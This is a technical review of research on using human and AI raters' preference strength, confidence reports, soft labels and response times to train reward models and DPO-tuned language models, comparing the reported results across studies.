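In the most recent comparison, from 2026, Khorasani and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, on the human ratings in HelpSteer3. Each final training run used about 19,200 rated comparisons, roughly half of those available. The models then answered 800 new prompts, and the Skywork reward model scored their answers.

The table shows how often each method's answers outscored those of plain DPO, counting ties as half a win. The last column gives results from a separate test of the 8B model on AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4.1 compares the model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's, and the score is corrected for length.

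| Method | Use of the rating | 1B, wins against DPO | 8B, wins against DPO | 8B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | None | 50% | 50% | 16.4% |
| Margins of 1, 2 and 3 | Margin | 50.6% | 54.8% | 15.7% |
| ODPO | Margin | 51.4% | 52.8% | 17.3% |
| MMPO | Soft label | 49.1% | 45.8% | 13.7% |
| SimPO | None | 51.2% | 58.9% | 15.3% |
| Margins and estimated noise | Margin | 55.9% | 55.8% | 17.0% |
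| The same, adjusted for length | Margin | 61.5% | 65.3% | 21.6% |

The win rates are uncertain by about 3.4 points either way. Margins alone made no difference to the 1B model and little to the 8B model. The 8B model won slightly more than half its comparisons, but its average score may not have improved, and it did no better than plain DPO on AlpacaEval. Khorasani and colleagues' version of ODPO, the offset method of Amini and colleagues, uses the same loss with margins three quarters as large, and its results are similar. On the smaller HelpSteer2 dataset, a 1B model trained with margins won 52.2% of comparisons on 224 prompts, with a confidence interval from 46% to 59%.

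These intervals reflect only the choice of prompts, because Khorasani and colleagues trained each model in the table once. They did retrain three earlier versions of their own method with a second random seed. The win rates moved by less than a point, but the average gain in score over DPO at least doubled. A difference of a few points between two rows could therefore come from variation between training runs.

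### Where the best result came from

The method in the last row clearly beat plain DPO under both judges. It adds margins, divides by an estimate of each prompt's noise, and divides each response's change in log-probability by the response's length. Only the margins and the noise estimate use the ratings.

Length may explain a good part of the gain. When Khorasani and colleagues kept the margins and the length adjustment but set the noise to 1 for every prompt, the 8B model won 56.6% of its comparisons with DPO. SimPO, which also adjusts for length but ignores the ratings, won 58.9%. They didn't test DPO with only the length adjustment, which would be needed to show what the ratings contribute.

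Adding the noise estimate improved the model, which beat the version without it in 57.7% of direct comparisons (interval 54% to 61%). But the estimate may have helped for some reason other than measuring the raters' noise. In an earlier version, Khorasani and colleagues trained a small network to predict from the prompt how much the raters' answers had varied. Its predictions were almost unrelated to the real variation on prompts it had not seen (correlation 0.015). The 1B model trained with this estimate still won 54.4% of comparisons on the 800 prompts, compared with 50.6% for margins alone and 55.9% for the better noise estimate.

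An estimate with almost no information about disagreement produced most of the improvement, although the differences are small enough that chance could account for some of them. Khorasani and colleagues also conclude that a noise estimate can be useful without being accurate.

### Tuning favored the most extreme soft labels

MMPO is the only method in the table that turns strength ratings into soft labels. Khorasani and colleagues tuned its constant γ on the 1B model, and the best value was 2.2, which gives even "slightly better" a label of 0.90. This was also the largest value they tried, so a larger one might have done better. As γ grows, all the labels approach 1 and MMPO becomes plain DPO, so the search was moving toward values that ignore the strength ratings. The tuned method still did no better than DPO in the later tests.

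This suggests that calibrated labels may not train the best model. If "slightly better" means that about two thirds of people agree, the accurate label would be 0.67, but a value close to it (γ = 0.7) trained a worse model than 0.90 did.

The result could also be explained by the choice of judge, because Skywork, which picked the winner, is itself a reward model. Soft labels limit how far training moves a model, and a reward model may give higher scores to models that have moved further in the direction it favors. People might have preferred the answers of a model trained on soft labels.

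The AlpacaEval result is only a partial check. GPT-4.1 also ranked MMPO below plain DPO, so the disappointing result doesn't depend on Skywork alone. But GPT-4.1 judged only the model trained with the winning value, and neither it nor any person compared that model with one trained on milder labels.

The search also kept DPO's β fixed at 0.05, where a label of 0.90 requires the two log-probability changes to differ by 44. A label of 0.75 would require the same difference if β were 0.025. The milder labels may have produced worse results only because, at that fixed β, they stopped training too early. A fair test of calibrated labels would tune β for each set of labels.

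### Reward models at NVIDIA and Meta

Earlier work supports weights somewhat better. In HelpSteer2-Preference (2024), Wang and colleagues trained reward models from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 6,766 pairs, using a plain loss, a loss with a margin and a weighted loss. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model has to score the better of two responses higher. They also trained language models with the DPO version of each loss.

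| Loss | RewardBench | RewardBench, after training on helpfulness scores | DPO version, AlpacaEval | DPO version, Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 | 41.1 | 52.6 |
| Weight | 92.7 | 93.7 | 41.0 | 52.9 |

Weighting pairs by strength raised the RewardBench score by 1.2 points, or by 1.0 when the model had first learned to predict raters' helpfulness scores. The gain appeared from both starting points, which is mildly reassuring. Compared with the plain loss, weighting raised scores by about three points on difficult chat and on safety, but lowered the reasoning score by about two.

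Wang and colleagues tried three learning rates for each loss, tested up to four saved versions of the model per run, and reported the one with the highest RewardBench score. Picking the best of about a dozen results by their scores on the test itself inflates every reported score and makes small differences less trustworthy. When they removed 42 prompts that overlapped with RewardBench, 0.4% of the data, the best weighted model's score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. If scores vary by roughly that much between runs, the 1.2-point gain is probably real, but not certain.

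The gain did not carry over to DPO. The standard error on AlpacaEval is about 1.7 points, and the 95% margin on Arena Hard is nearly 3, so the three DPO models are indistinguishable. Wang and colleagues call the weighted version the best of the three, but the figures don't support this. Replacing DPO with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method, had a much larger effect, raising AlpacaEval to 57.6 and Arena Hard to 85.0. That run used a weighted reward model, and they did not repeat it with a plain one, so we don't know whether the extra RewardBench points led to better answers.

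The way raters gave their choices also affected performance. The DPO model trained on direct comparisons scored 40.4 on AlpacaEval, while one trained on choices inferred from separate helpfulness scores scored 32.6. This difference of about eight points is much larger than the gain from using the strength of raters' preferences, which was less than one point.

How disagreement was handled affected the RewardBench score about as much as the weights did. Putting back the 10% of pairs on which raters differed most lowered the score from 93.7 to 92.7, and using every rating instead of the three closest to each other lowered it to 92.3. These results support filtering if the goal is to pick the designated better response. But RewardBench doesn't measure whether a model predicts that people are divided, so it can't show how much filtering hurt calibration.

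For Meta's Llama 2 in 2023, Touvron and colleagues found that a margin made the helpfulness reward model more accurate on pairs with a clear winner. A larger margin helped more on those pairs but made the model worse on close ones. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit shrank as the data grew. One would expect the benefit to shrink if a strength rating mainly replaces evidence that a model could otherwise gather from similar pairs.

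Llama 3's filter keeps only pairs in the top two levels, in effect giving each pair a weight of 1 or 0. Liu and colleagues, who proposed the wisdom-of-the-crowd assumption, object that this throws away work raters have already done.

### When a model writes the labels

The largest gains from graded labels come from experiments without human raters. Liu and colleagues used a strong reward model to estimate, for each of about 80,000 preference pairs, the probability that the first response is better. They produced several kinds of label that all averaged to this probability and trained two small reward models on each kind. The table shows how often these models picked the better response, averaged over five runs.

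| Labels | Llama 1B, similar pairs | Llama 1B, RewardBench | Gemma 2B, similar pairs | Gemma 2B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (0 or 1) | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

The kind of label hardly mattered on pairs similar to the training data. On RewardBench, models trained on exact probabilities scored about five points higher than those trained on hard labels, well beyond the variation between runs. Roughly two thirds or more of this gain came from going from two levels to three, which only adds a tie. Going from three levels to five, which is similar to adding "slightly better" to a scale, added 0.8 points for one model and nothing for the other.

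One reason to expect smaller gains with human raters is that Liu and colleagues' hard labels seem to have been very noisy, which left more room for graded labels to improve on them. They produced each hard label by tossing a coin weighted by the reward model's probability. The trained models' average loss was about 0.57, which is what a perfect predictor would get if every label were a 74-to-26 coin toss. In that case, about a quarter of the hard labels would have contradicted the reward model's preference.

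Liu and colleagues chose the reward model that supplied the probabilities partly because it ranked first on RewardBench at the time. Exact probabilities convey more of a teacher model's knowledge than coin tosses do, so the small models may have done better on RewardBench by imitating a model that was already good at it. A human rater who says "slightly better" conveys only what that person noticed.

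*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) also takes preference strength from a model, using GPT-4.1 to judge in which of two preference pairs the chosen response was more clearly better. This resembles asking raters which of two comparisons is easier, but a model's judgments can't show how well people would answer.

An experiment with images of digits shows that using models for both labeling and judging can be misleading. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) recruited 480 people to label two sets of images, with about six people per image. One set was MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The other contained ambiguous shapes that a program had made by blending two digits, and a classifier had given these soft labels. People's most common answer differed from the classifier's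 for about a third of the ambiguous images.

The next table gives accuracy on the ambiguous images that divided people, for the most capable of the three small networks in the study.

| Training labels | Accuracy by the classifier's labels | Accuracy by people's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's soft labels | 88.0% | 56.3% |
| People's soft labels | 59.4% | 65.1% |

The network trained on the classifier's labels looks nearly 30 points better when scored against those labels, but is 9 points worse when scored against people's answers. Pavlovic and colleagues note that the result applies to one way of generating labels, and a modern language model may imitate people's judgments much better. But if the problem remained, an experiment in which models both write the labels and judge the results could not reveal it.

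### Calibration of the trained model

The evidence that soft labels improve calibration is much stronger, though most of it comes from classification. Collecting several labels per item can help in two ways. The most common answer may correct a wrong label, and the split between answers may add information. Earlier studies often didn't separate these effects. Pavlovic and colleagues did so by comparing networks trained on the original labels, on people's most common answer, and on the full split.

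On images where people disagreed, training the most capable network on the full split of answers instead of the most common answer raised accuracy by 2.9 points for MNIST and 4.4 points for the ambiguous set. The effect on probabilities was larger. Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the split of people's answers (0 is a perfect match), fell from 1.66 to 0.67 on these images in MNIST and from 0.91 to 0.48 in the ambiguous set. It stayed at about 0.18 on MNIST images where everyone agreed.

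Some of the improvement could come from making every prediction less confident, since uninformative soft labels produced most of the improvement in the photograph study by Collins and colleagues. But the networks also became less confident on the images that people found uncertain. On MNIST, the correlation between a network's confidence and the share of people who had marked an image as uncertain was −0.70 with soft labels and −0.47 with hard ones. Lowering confidence equally on every image would not strengthen that correlation much.

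In *Soft-Label Training Preserves Epistemic Uncertainty*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern that extends to language. They trained small classifiers on top of fixed text or image models, ten times for each kind of label.

| Task | People per item | Accuracy, hard → soft | Divergence from people's answers, hard → soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 100 | 51.8% → 55.3% | 0.367 → 0.319 |
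| How polite is this text? | About 7 | 52.0% → 52.0% | 0.430 → 0.361 |
| What does this photograph show? | 50 | 78.5% → 78.1% | 0.596 → 0.406 |

Soft labels brought the models' probabilities closer to people's answers on all three tasks, but improved accuracy on only one. Singh and colleagues report that the divergence fell by an average of 32%, but it fell that much only on the photograph task. On the two language tasks, it fell by 13% and 16%.

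In both studies the soft labels came from counting several people's answers, so the results support recording the share of raters who agree. They don't show that one rater's reported confidence can replace that count. Pavlovic and colleagues also warn against assuming that their results hold for language, where people disagree for different reasons.

For preference models, the only direct evidence of better calibration comes from simulated labels. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced a quarter of the hard labels with ties. Accuracy on similar pairs rose by about a point for both models. For the Gemma model, the loss measured against the labeling model's probabilities fell from 6.48 to 0.60. Always answering 50% would give a loss of 0.69, so the probabilities from the model trained only on hard labels were much less accurate than that constant guess, even though it picked the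 right response 94% of the time. Training only on ties failed, as expected, because a model can fit them by giving every response the same score.

Human raters' hard labels don't always cause this problem. Bai and colleagues' helpfulness models were well calibrated, so a developer should check a model's calibration before paying for graded labels to improve it. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Khorasani and colleagues report whether human strength ratings brought their models' probabilities closer to the share of raters who preferred each response.

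### Does the confidence report itself add anything?

A direct test would be to train models on the same human choices with the original confidence reports, with corrected reports, and with reports shuffled at random between pairs. If shuffled reports produced an equally good model, the benefit would come from softening or reweighting the data rather than from the raters' knowledge. Khorasani and colleagues did not train on shuffled or corrected reports.

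Pavlovic and colleagues come close to testing this for one kind of report, in which participants marked "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. One set of soft labels counted "unsure" the same as "yes", and another counted it half as much. On the images that people disagreed about, the two sets produced almost identical results. Accuracy differed by less than two points, with neither set consistently ahead, and the divergence differed by at most 0.011.

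Knowing which digits people considered possible was useful, but also knowing how sure they were added almost nothing. However, rescaling each person's answers to add up to 1 weakened the test. Someone who marked "unsure" for a 7 and "no" for everything else produced the same label as someone who was certain of the 7. Raters who have chosen one response from a preference pair can express only this kind of doubt, about the response they chose.

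Soft labels made from people's confidence reports improved Wu and colleagues' classifiers of tweets and articles, whether or not the reports were corrected. This is a little more evidence that graded labels can produce better models.

### Over-optimization

The evidence that graded labels reduce over-optimization comes from simulated labels. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* used the language model PaLM 2-L to generate preference probabilities for pairs of summaries, assistant responses and plans. The researchers included closely matched responses so that many labels would fall between 0.7 and 0.9. They report that graded labels reduced over-optimization, and that geometric averaging produced better answers than hard labels, most clearly on data where most labels were in that range.

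Ordinary soft-label DPO did poorly on the same kind of data, even though it is designed to match the labels. Liu and colleagues' reward models, by contrast, improved with ordinary soft labels. The results may differ because a developer can train a reward model to predict 70% for a close pair and decide separately how strongly to push the language model toward high scores, while in DPO a label of 0.7 also limits how much the model's writing can change. MMPO did best in tuning with labels that set almost no limit, which fits this explanation.

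A developer with calibrated labels may therefore get more from them by training a separate reward model than by using them directly in DPO. This has not yet been tested with human ratings. Measuring over-optimization would require tracking people's opinion of the answers as training continues, but the experiments on HelpSteer used automatic judges. Khorasani and colleagues also stopped after about half a pass through HelpSteer3, which may be too early for over-optimization to appear.

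## Is a confidence report worth more than a second opinion or an AI rater's probability?

In the experiments so far, the clearest gains from graded labels came from several people's votes or from another model, not from one rater's confidence report. A developer with a fixed budget could pay for confidence reports, second opinions, more pairs, or an AI rater that gives every pair a probability. *ResponseRank* compares three signals from human raters on the same pairs: stated preference strength, agreement with other raters, and response time.

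### Ranking a rater's own judgments

*ResponseRank* trains on the order of each rater's strength ratings instead of turning them into numbers. The method has four steps.

1. Group the comparisons by rater, so that each person's ratings compete only with that person's other ratings.
2. Within each group, form short rankings of comparisons, with the strongest preference at the top.
3. Add an anchor to the bottom of each ranking, a dummy entry whose score difference is zero.
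4. Train the reward model to make these rankings as probable as possible.

The probability of a ranking comes from the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to longer lists. Suppose a rater clearly prefers A to B and slightly prefers C to D. If the reward model's score differences for the two comparisons are g₁ and g₂, the probability of this ranking is

e^g₁ / (e^g₁ + e^g₂ + 1) × e^g₂ / (e^g₂ + 1),

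where the 1 stands for the anchor. With differences of 2 and 1, the probability is 0.49. If the model has them the wrong way round, it falls to 0.22, so training pushes the clear preference toward the larger difference. Bradley-Terry would give the two choices a joint probability of 0.64 in both cases, because it ignores which preference was stronger. When a ranking contains only one comparison, the formula becomes sigmoid(g), the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability. Pairs without a strength rating can therefore go into the same training run.

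### Four raters against one rating

The researchers tested the method on MultiPref, in which four raters judged each pair and marked their preferences as clear or slight. For each training pair, they drew one of the four judgments at random to simulate a single rater, and dropped it if it was a tie. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model using different signals to order the rankings. The table gives average scores on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the reward model test, over 30 runs with different splits of the data.

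| Signal used for the rankings | Judgments needed per pair | Score | Change from plain Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain Bradley-Terry) | 1 | 52.6 | |
| Agreement among four raters | 4 | 55.6 | +3.0 |
| Stated strength | 1 | 53.2 | +0.6 |
| Random order | 1 | 47.7 | −4.9 |
| Response time | 1 | 47.2 | −5.4 |

The gain from stated strength could easily be due to chance (p = 0.414). The researchers suggest it was small because self-reported strength is noisy and because a ranking needs both a clear and a slight preference from the same rater. Raters marked more preferences as slight than as clear, so a third of the comparisons had no match and were used in training as plain Bradley-Terry pairs.

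The random order is a rough version of the shuffled-report test. Stated strength beat it by 5.5 points, so the ratings probably contain some information. But misleading rankings could not affect the unpartnered third of the comparisons, which explains some of that difference. Ranking at random lowers the result by about five points, so a signal has to be fairly good for this method to benefit from it.

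Much of the apparent gain from using stated strength on held-out MultiPref pairs came from less overfitting. The model using stated strength picked the preferred response 73.9% of the time, compared with 70.9% for plain Bradley-Terry. But a plain model that stopped after two passes through the data instead of three reached 74.2%, and even random rankings reached 72.2%.

The agreement signal also contains strength ratings. A clear vote for A counts as 1 and a slight vote as 0.5, votes for B count as negative, and the score is the total divided by four. Four slight votes for A give 0.5, the same as three clear votes for A and one clear vote for B. Changing the value of a slight vote to 0.25 or 0.75 made little difference, but the experiment doesn't show how large the gain would have been from the four choices alone, without strength ratings.

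Using the same scores as soft labels raised the RewardBench 2 result by only 0.5 points (p = 0.314). This is a poor test of agreement shares, because the conversion gives a label of 0.75 when four people all choose A but prefer it only slightly.

More importantly, measuring agreement takes four judgments per pair, while raters can state strength as part of the one judgment the project already pays for. The researchers also trained on parts of the data, which allows a rough comparison at equal cost, since four judgments on a quarter of the pairs cost as much as one judgment on all of them. With 20–30% of the pairs, the agreement method scored 37.7–41.2 on RewardBench 2, far below the 53.2 for stated strength on all the pairs. On MultiPref, it scored 74.5–75.0%, slightly above stated strength's 73.9%.

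Second opinions may therefore help a little on familiar material, but in this test they didn't make up for training on fewer prompts. Some of the loss may come from shorter training, because three passes through a quarter of the pairs give only a quarter as many updates. Keeping all the pairs but collecting extra votes on only a few didn't help much either, and the gain on RewardBench 2 disappeared when about 75% of the pairs had no agreement score.

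### What 4,000 judgments buy

Suppose a project can afford 4,000 judgments. It can collect a choice and a confidence report on each of 4,000 pairs, or four votes on each of 1,000 pairs.

The prompts fall into 40 types, and each type gets 100 judgments. Within one type, 70% of raters prefer the longer response on average, but the share varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The table shows the typical error of each plan if the project uses only the choices.

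| What the project wants to know | 4,000 pairs, one choice each | 1,000 pairs, four votes each |
|---|---|---|
| Average share for this type of prompt | 4.6 points | 5.3 points |
| Share for one pair that splits 70 to 30 | 46 points | 23 points |

Rating more pairs gives a better average than having four people rate each pair, because the peculiarities of a pair affect all four of its ratings. The difference is small here, but it grows if pairs within a type vary more. The larger sample also covers four times as many prompts, which matters if the reward model will score responses to unfamiliar prompts.

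Four votes are better for learning about individual pairs, but their error of 23 points is still large. A rater who estimates the agreement share with a smaller error is worth more on that pair than four voters.

Second opinions can also show whether raters disagree about individual pairs, which single choices can't. For example, raters might split 70 to 30 in favor of the longer response on every pair in one set, while in another set they all prefer the longer response on 70% of the pairs and the shorter one on the rest. Single choices would favor the longer response 70% of the time in both sets. With four votes per pair, about 75% of the pairs in the first set would get mixed votes, and none in the second set would. Confidence reports might also distinguish the two sets, but the project needs some second opinions to find out whether they do.

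A project that only needs to compare models can also favor many pairs over many votes per pair in its test set. Halpern and colleagues prove that the randomness of a small panel adds the same amount, on average, to every model's squared error. On a 70/30 pair with four voters, even a perfect prediction has an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.3 / 4 = 0.0525. The added error makes every model look worse than it is but doesn't change their order.

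### The price of a report

Peng and colleagues' study of phone screens gives a rough idea of how much information a second opinion adds. With only one person's choice, the best forecast is a 62.4% chance that another person will agree, which gives a Brier score of 0.235. With two people's choices, the average score improves to 0.225. If the two agree, a third person joins them 70% of the time, and if they disagree, the third is equally likely to side with either.

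The second opinion therefore improves the score by 0.009. The participants' strength ratings improved it by 0.002 when the target was the majority's choice, and would probably improve it by less when the target is one other person's choice. So the second opinion adds at least four times as much information. But it takes about 79 seconds of reading, if raters work at the speed of those in Broukhim and colleagues' study, while a confidence report takes about 6 seconds. The report may therefore add as much information per minute of a rater's time, or more.

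These figures come from different tasks, so they aren't enough to choose between the two. But they do show why a report could be worth collecting even if it contains little information. Collecting reports on 4,000 pairs would take about seven hours, enough time for the raters to judge about 320 more pairs. In *ResponseRank*'s test, the last tenth of the data made no difference to the plain model's score, so judging 8% more pairs wouldn't clearly have been a better use of the time.

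### Response times

How long raters take to decide is also informative, and most rating software can record it without asking them any extra questions. The diffusion model from psychology describes a decision as noisy evidence building up until enough of it favors one option. The bigger the difference between the options, the faster the evidence builds up, so quick decisions suggest strong preferences.

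*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses this model to learn scores from choices and decision times together. If nearly everyone prefers A, one more vote for A adds almost no information about the size of the gap between the scores of A and B, but the decision time is still informative. In the model, the gap equals the average choice (counted as +1 for A and −1 for B) divided by the average decision time, in suitable units.

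If a developer uses estimated response times in this formula, any errors in them carry over to the scores. Sawarni and colleagues designed a loss that largely cancels these errors. They prove that when the scores depend linearly on known features of the options, the error of estimates from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the true scores, but grows much more slowly when response times are added.

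Applying their formulas to one kind of pair at a time shows where the gain comes from.

| Share choosing A | Average decision time (evenly divided pair = 1) | Value of one timed choice |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.94 | 1.1 untimed choices |
| 90% | 0.73 | 2.0 untimed choices |
| 98% | 0.49 | 6.3 untimed choices |

Response times are valuable mainly on pairs where nearly all raters choose the same response, because it is hard to tell from choices alone how strongly they prefer it. On a pair that splits 70 to 30, a project would gain about as much by collecting 12% more choices as by recording response times.

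Even these gains assume that the diffusion model is exactly right and that the project can separate the time raters spend deciding from the time they spend reading. Sawarni and colleagues simulated all their response times from the same diffusion model. Their image test used real prompts and pictures, but the preferences came from a scoring model.

The human response times in MultiPref were much less informative. They rose with the length of the text (the median correlation within a rater was 0.47) but had almost no relationship with agreement among raters (−0.05 to −0.08, depending on how the researchers grouped the data). Rankings based on response time did no better than random ones. The researchers note that the recorded time also included rating strength, judging separate qualities and justifying choices. A single click straight after reading might give a cleaner signal, but the time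 would still include reading two responses that can run to hundreds of words.

### How raters read

Tracking where raters look can help separate time spent reading from time spent hesitating. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) collected judgments from 300 people on 1,000 pairs, with three people per pair. The text was blurry until the rater moved the mouse over it, so the software could record which words each person read and in what order.

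Raters went back and forth between the two responses in about 18% of judgments, and those who disagreed with each other did so more often. Raters who disagreed also read more slowly, as the diffusion model predicts (338 milliseconds per word, compared with 315). But rereading in general was more common among raters who agreed. The researchers suggest flagging people who reread repeatedly as possibly unsure, but in their results, switching between the responses is the better warning sign.

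These effects are too small to grade individual labels. Agreement's associations with rereading and with switching each correspond to a correlation of about 0.06. The mouse tracking also slowed people down, the main complaint in a pilot study. Reading behavior may be more useful for checking how raters work. They often skipped the end of a response, especially one they went on to reject. A rater who stops early may miss a serious error and still report high confidence.

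### Training an AI rater to predict the split

An AI rater can give a probability for every pair at little cost, but that probability needs checking just as a person's does. In Anthropic's 2022 work on Constitutional AI, an AI rater compared responses against written principles. When it reasoned step by step first, its probabilities were usually close to 0 or 1 and poorly calibrated. Anthropic got better results by limiting them to between 40% and 60%, but this also capped the target score difference at 0.4, even for the clearest preferences.

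More recent work trains the AI rater to give better probabilities. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained two language models to state the probability that response B is better, with the Brier or logarithmic scoring rule as the reward. Both rules are proper, so one vote on each training pair was enough to reward accurate forecasts of the vote share. Training adjusts a model to increase its reward, whereas human raters may ignore a bonus of half a cent.

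The table shows calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Source of the probability | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Model states it immediately | 11.8 | 18.5 |
| Model reasons first | 8.7 | 16.9 |
| Model's internal probabilities, corrected by temperature scaling | 8.3 | 15.3 |
| Training with the Brier reward | 8.8 | 10.2 |
| Training with the logarithmic reward | 11.4 | 14.7 |

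Training with the Brier reward made Qwen much better calibrated. For Gemma, it did no better than asking the untrained model to reason first, and slightly worse than temperature scaling, which needs some checked judgments but no retraining.

Training helped both models predict how votes would split on individual pairs. For Gemma, the mean squared error was 0.076 with the Brier reward, compared with 0.107 for reasoning alone and 0.084 for temperature scaling. Even with the Brier reward, the typical prediction was about 28 percentage points away from the measured share. Part of that gap is noise, because each share comes from only ten votes.

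The votes came from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged each pair while playing randomly chosen personas. The results therefore show that one model can learn to predict the votes of another's simulated population, but not that it can predict how people's votes would split. Li and colleagues also tested their models on 1,000 pairs, each judged by three people. The Gemma model trained with the Brier reward agreed with the human verdict 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. This is useful evidence of how well the models predict people's choices, but it doesn't test the models' probabilities.

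The experiment also compared two ways to spend a labeling budget of 50,000 votes. Models trained with the Brier reward on 50,000 pairs with one vote each predicted the splits better than models trained on 5,000 pairs with ten votes each. Li and colleagues credit the greater variety of prompts, but the training methods also differed. The models trained on single votes used reinforcement learning, while those trained on vote shares imitated written answers. Qwen trained with the logarithmic reward on the 50,000 pairs also did slightly worse than Qwen trained on the 5,000, so variety may well help but can't fully explain the results.

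### Weighting pairs by an AI rater's confidence

A probability can also serve as a weight. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained a small AI rater on part of a human-labeled dataset and used it to label the rest. A larger model then trained on these labels, with each pair's loss multiplied by

weight = 2 × (probability of the chosen response − 0.5).

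A probability of 50% gives a weight of 0, 75% gives 0.5, and certainty gives 1. The method therefore gives almost no weight to pairs on which the AI rater is unsure.

With human labels for only 20% of the data, a model trained this way scored 70.3%, compared with 69.7% for ordinary DPO on all the human labels. The score is how often a separate reward model rated the trained model's answer higher than the one it gave before preference training. Afzali and colleagues ran each experiment once, so the 0.6-point difference shows only that the two methods performed about equally well. Even equal performance would mean that far fewer human labels are needed.

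The small AI raters matched the human label on only 63–69% of held-out pairs. Giving their doubtful choices little weight seems to help. When weights ranged from 0.5 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1, the average score for the Qwen models fell from 72.7% to 69.4%.

They call the weight well calibrated but show only that it lies between 0 and 1. They don't show that, for example, choices given a probability of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. Because a reward model judged the answers, the method may also favor patterns that reward models learn easily, such as a preference for longer responses. Ruling this out would require a human judge.

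### Where human reports still help

The AI raters in these two studies depend on either a large model's simulated votes or a set of human labels. A project that aims to represent real people has to check its AI rater's probabilities against human votes. A few hundred pairs with several human votes each would show whether the AI rater has only learned to imitate another model, as a network did in Pavlovic and colleagues' digit study. The same votes could test the raters' confidence reports.

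Koriat found that confidence helps predict which choices a person will repeat, so human reports are also useful when the target is one person. An AI rater's prediction of how a population will vote doesn't show whether one user's preference for short answers is firm or a passing mood, but the user can report that in a few seconds.

A rater may also know why a pair is difficult. On the medicine pair, an accurate forecast that 60% of people will choose A doesn't show whether people have different tastes or can't tell which medical claim is true. Several clicks on "I can't judge this pair" would show which.

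For ordinary pairs, an AI rater's probability can help decide where to spend money on second opinions. A project could send a pair to another person when the human rater and the AI rater both report high confidence in opposite choices. Either may have noticed something the other missed, and a hard label would hide the conflict. The project should also send a random sample of the remaining pairs, because a response's confident tone can fool both a person and an AI rater.
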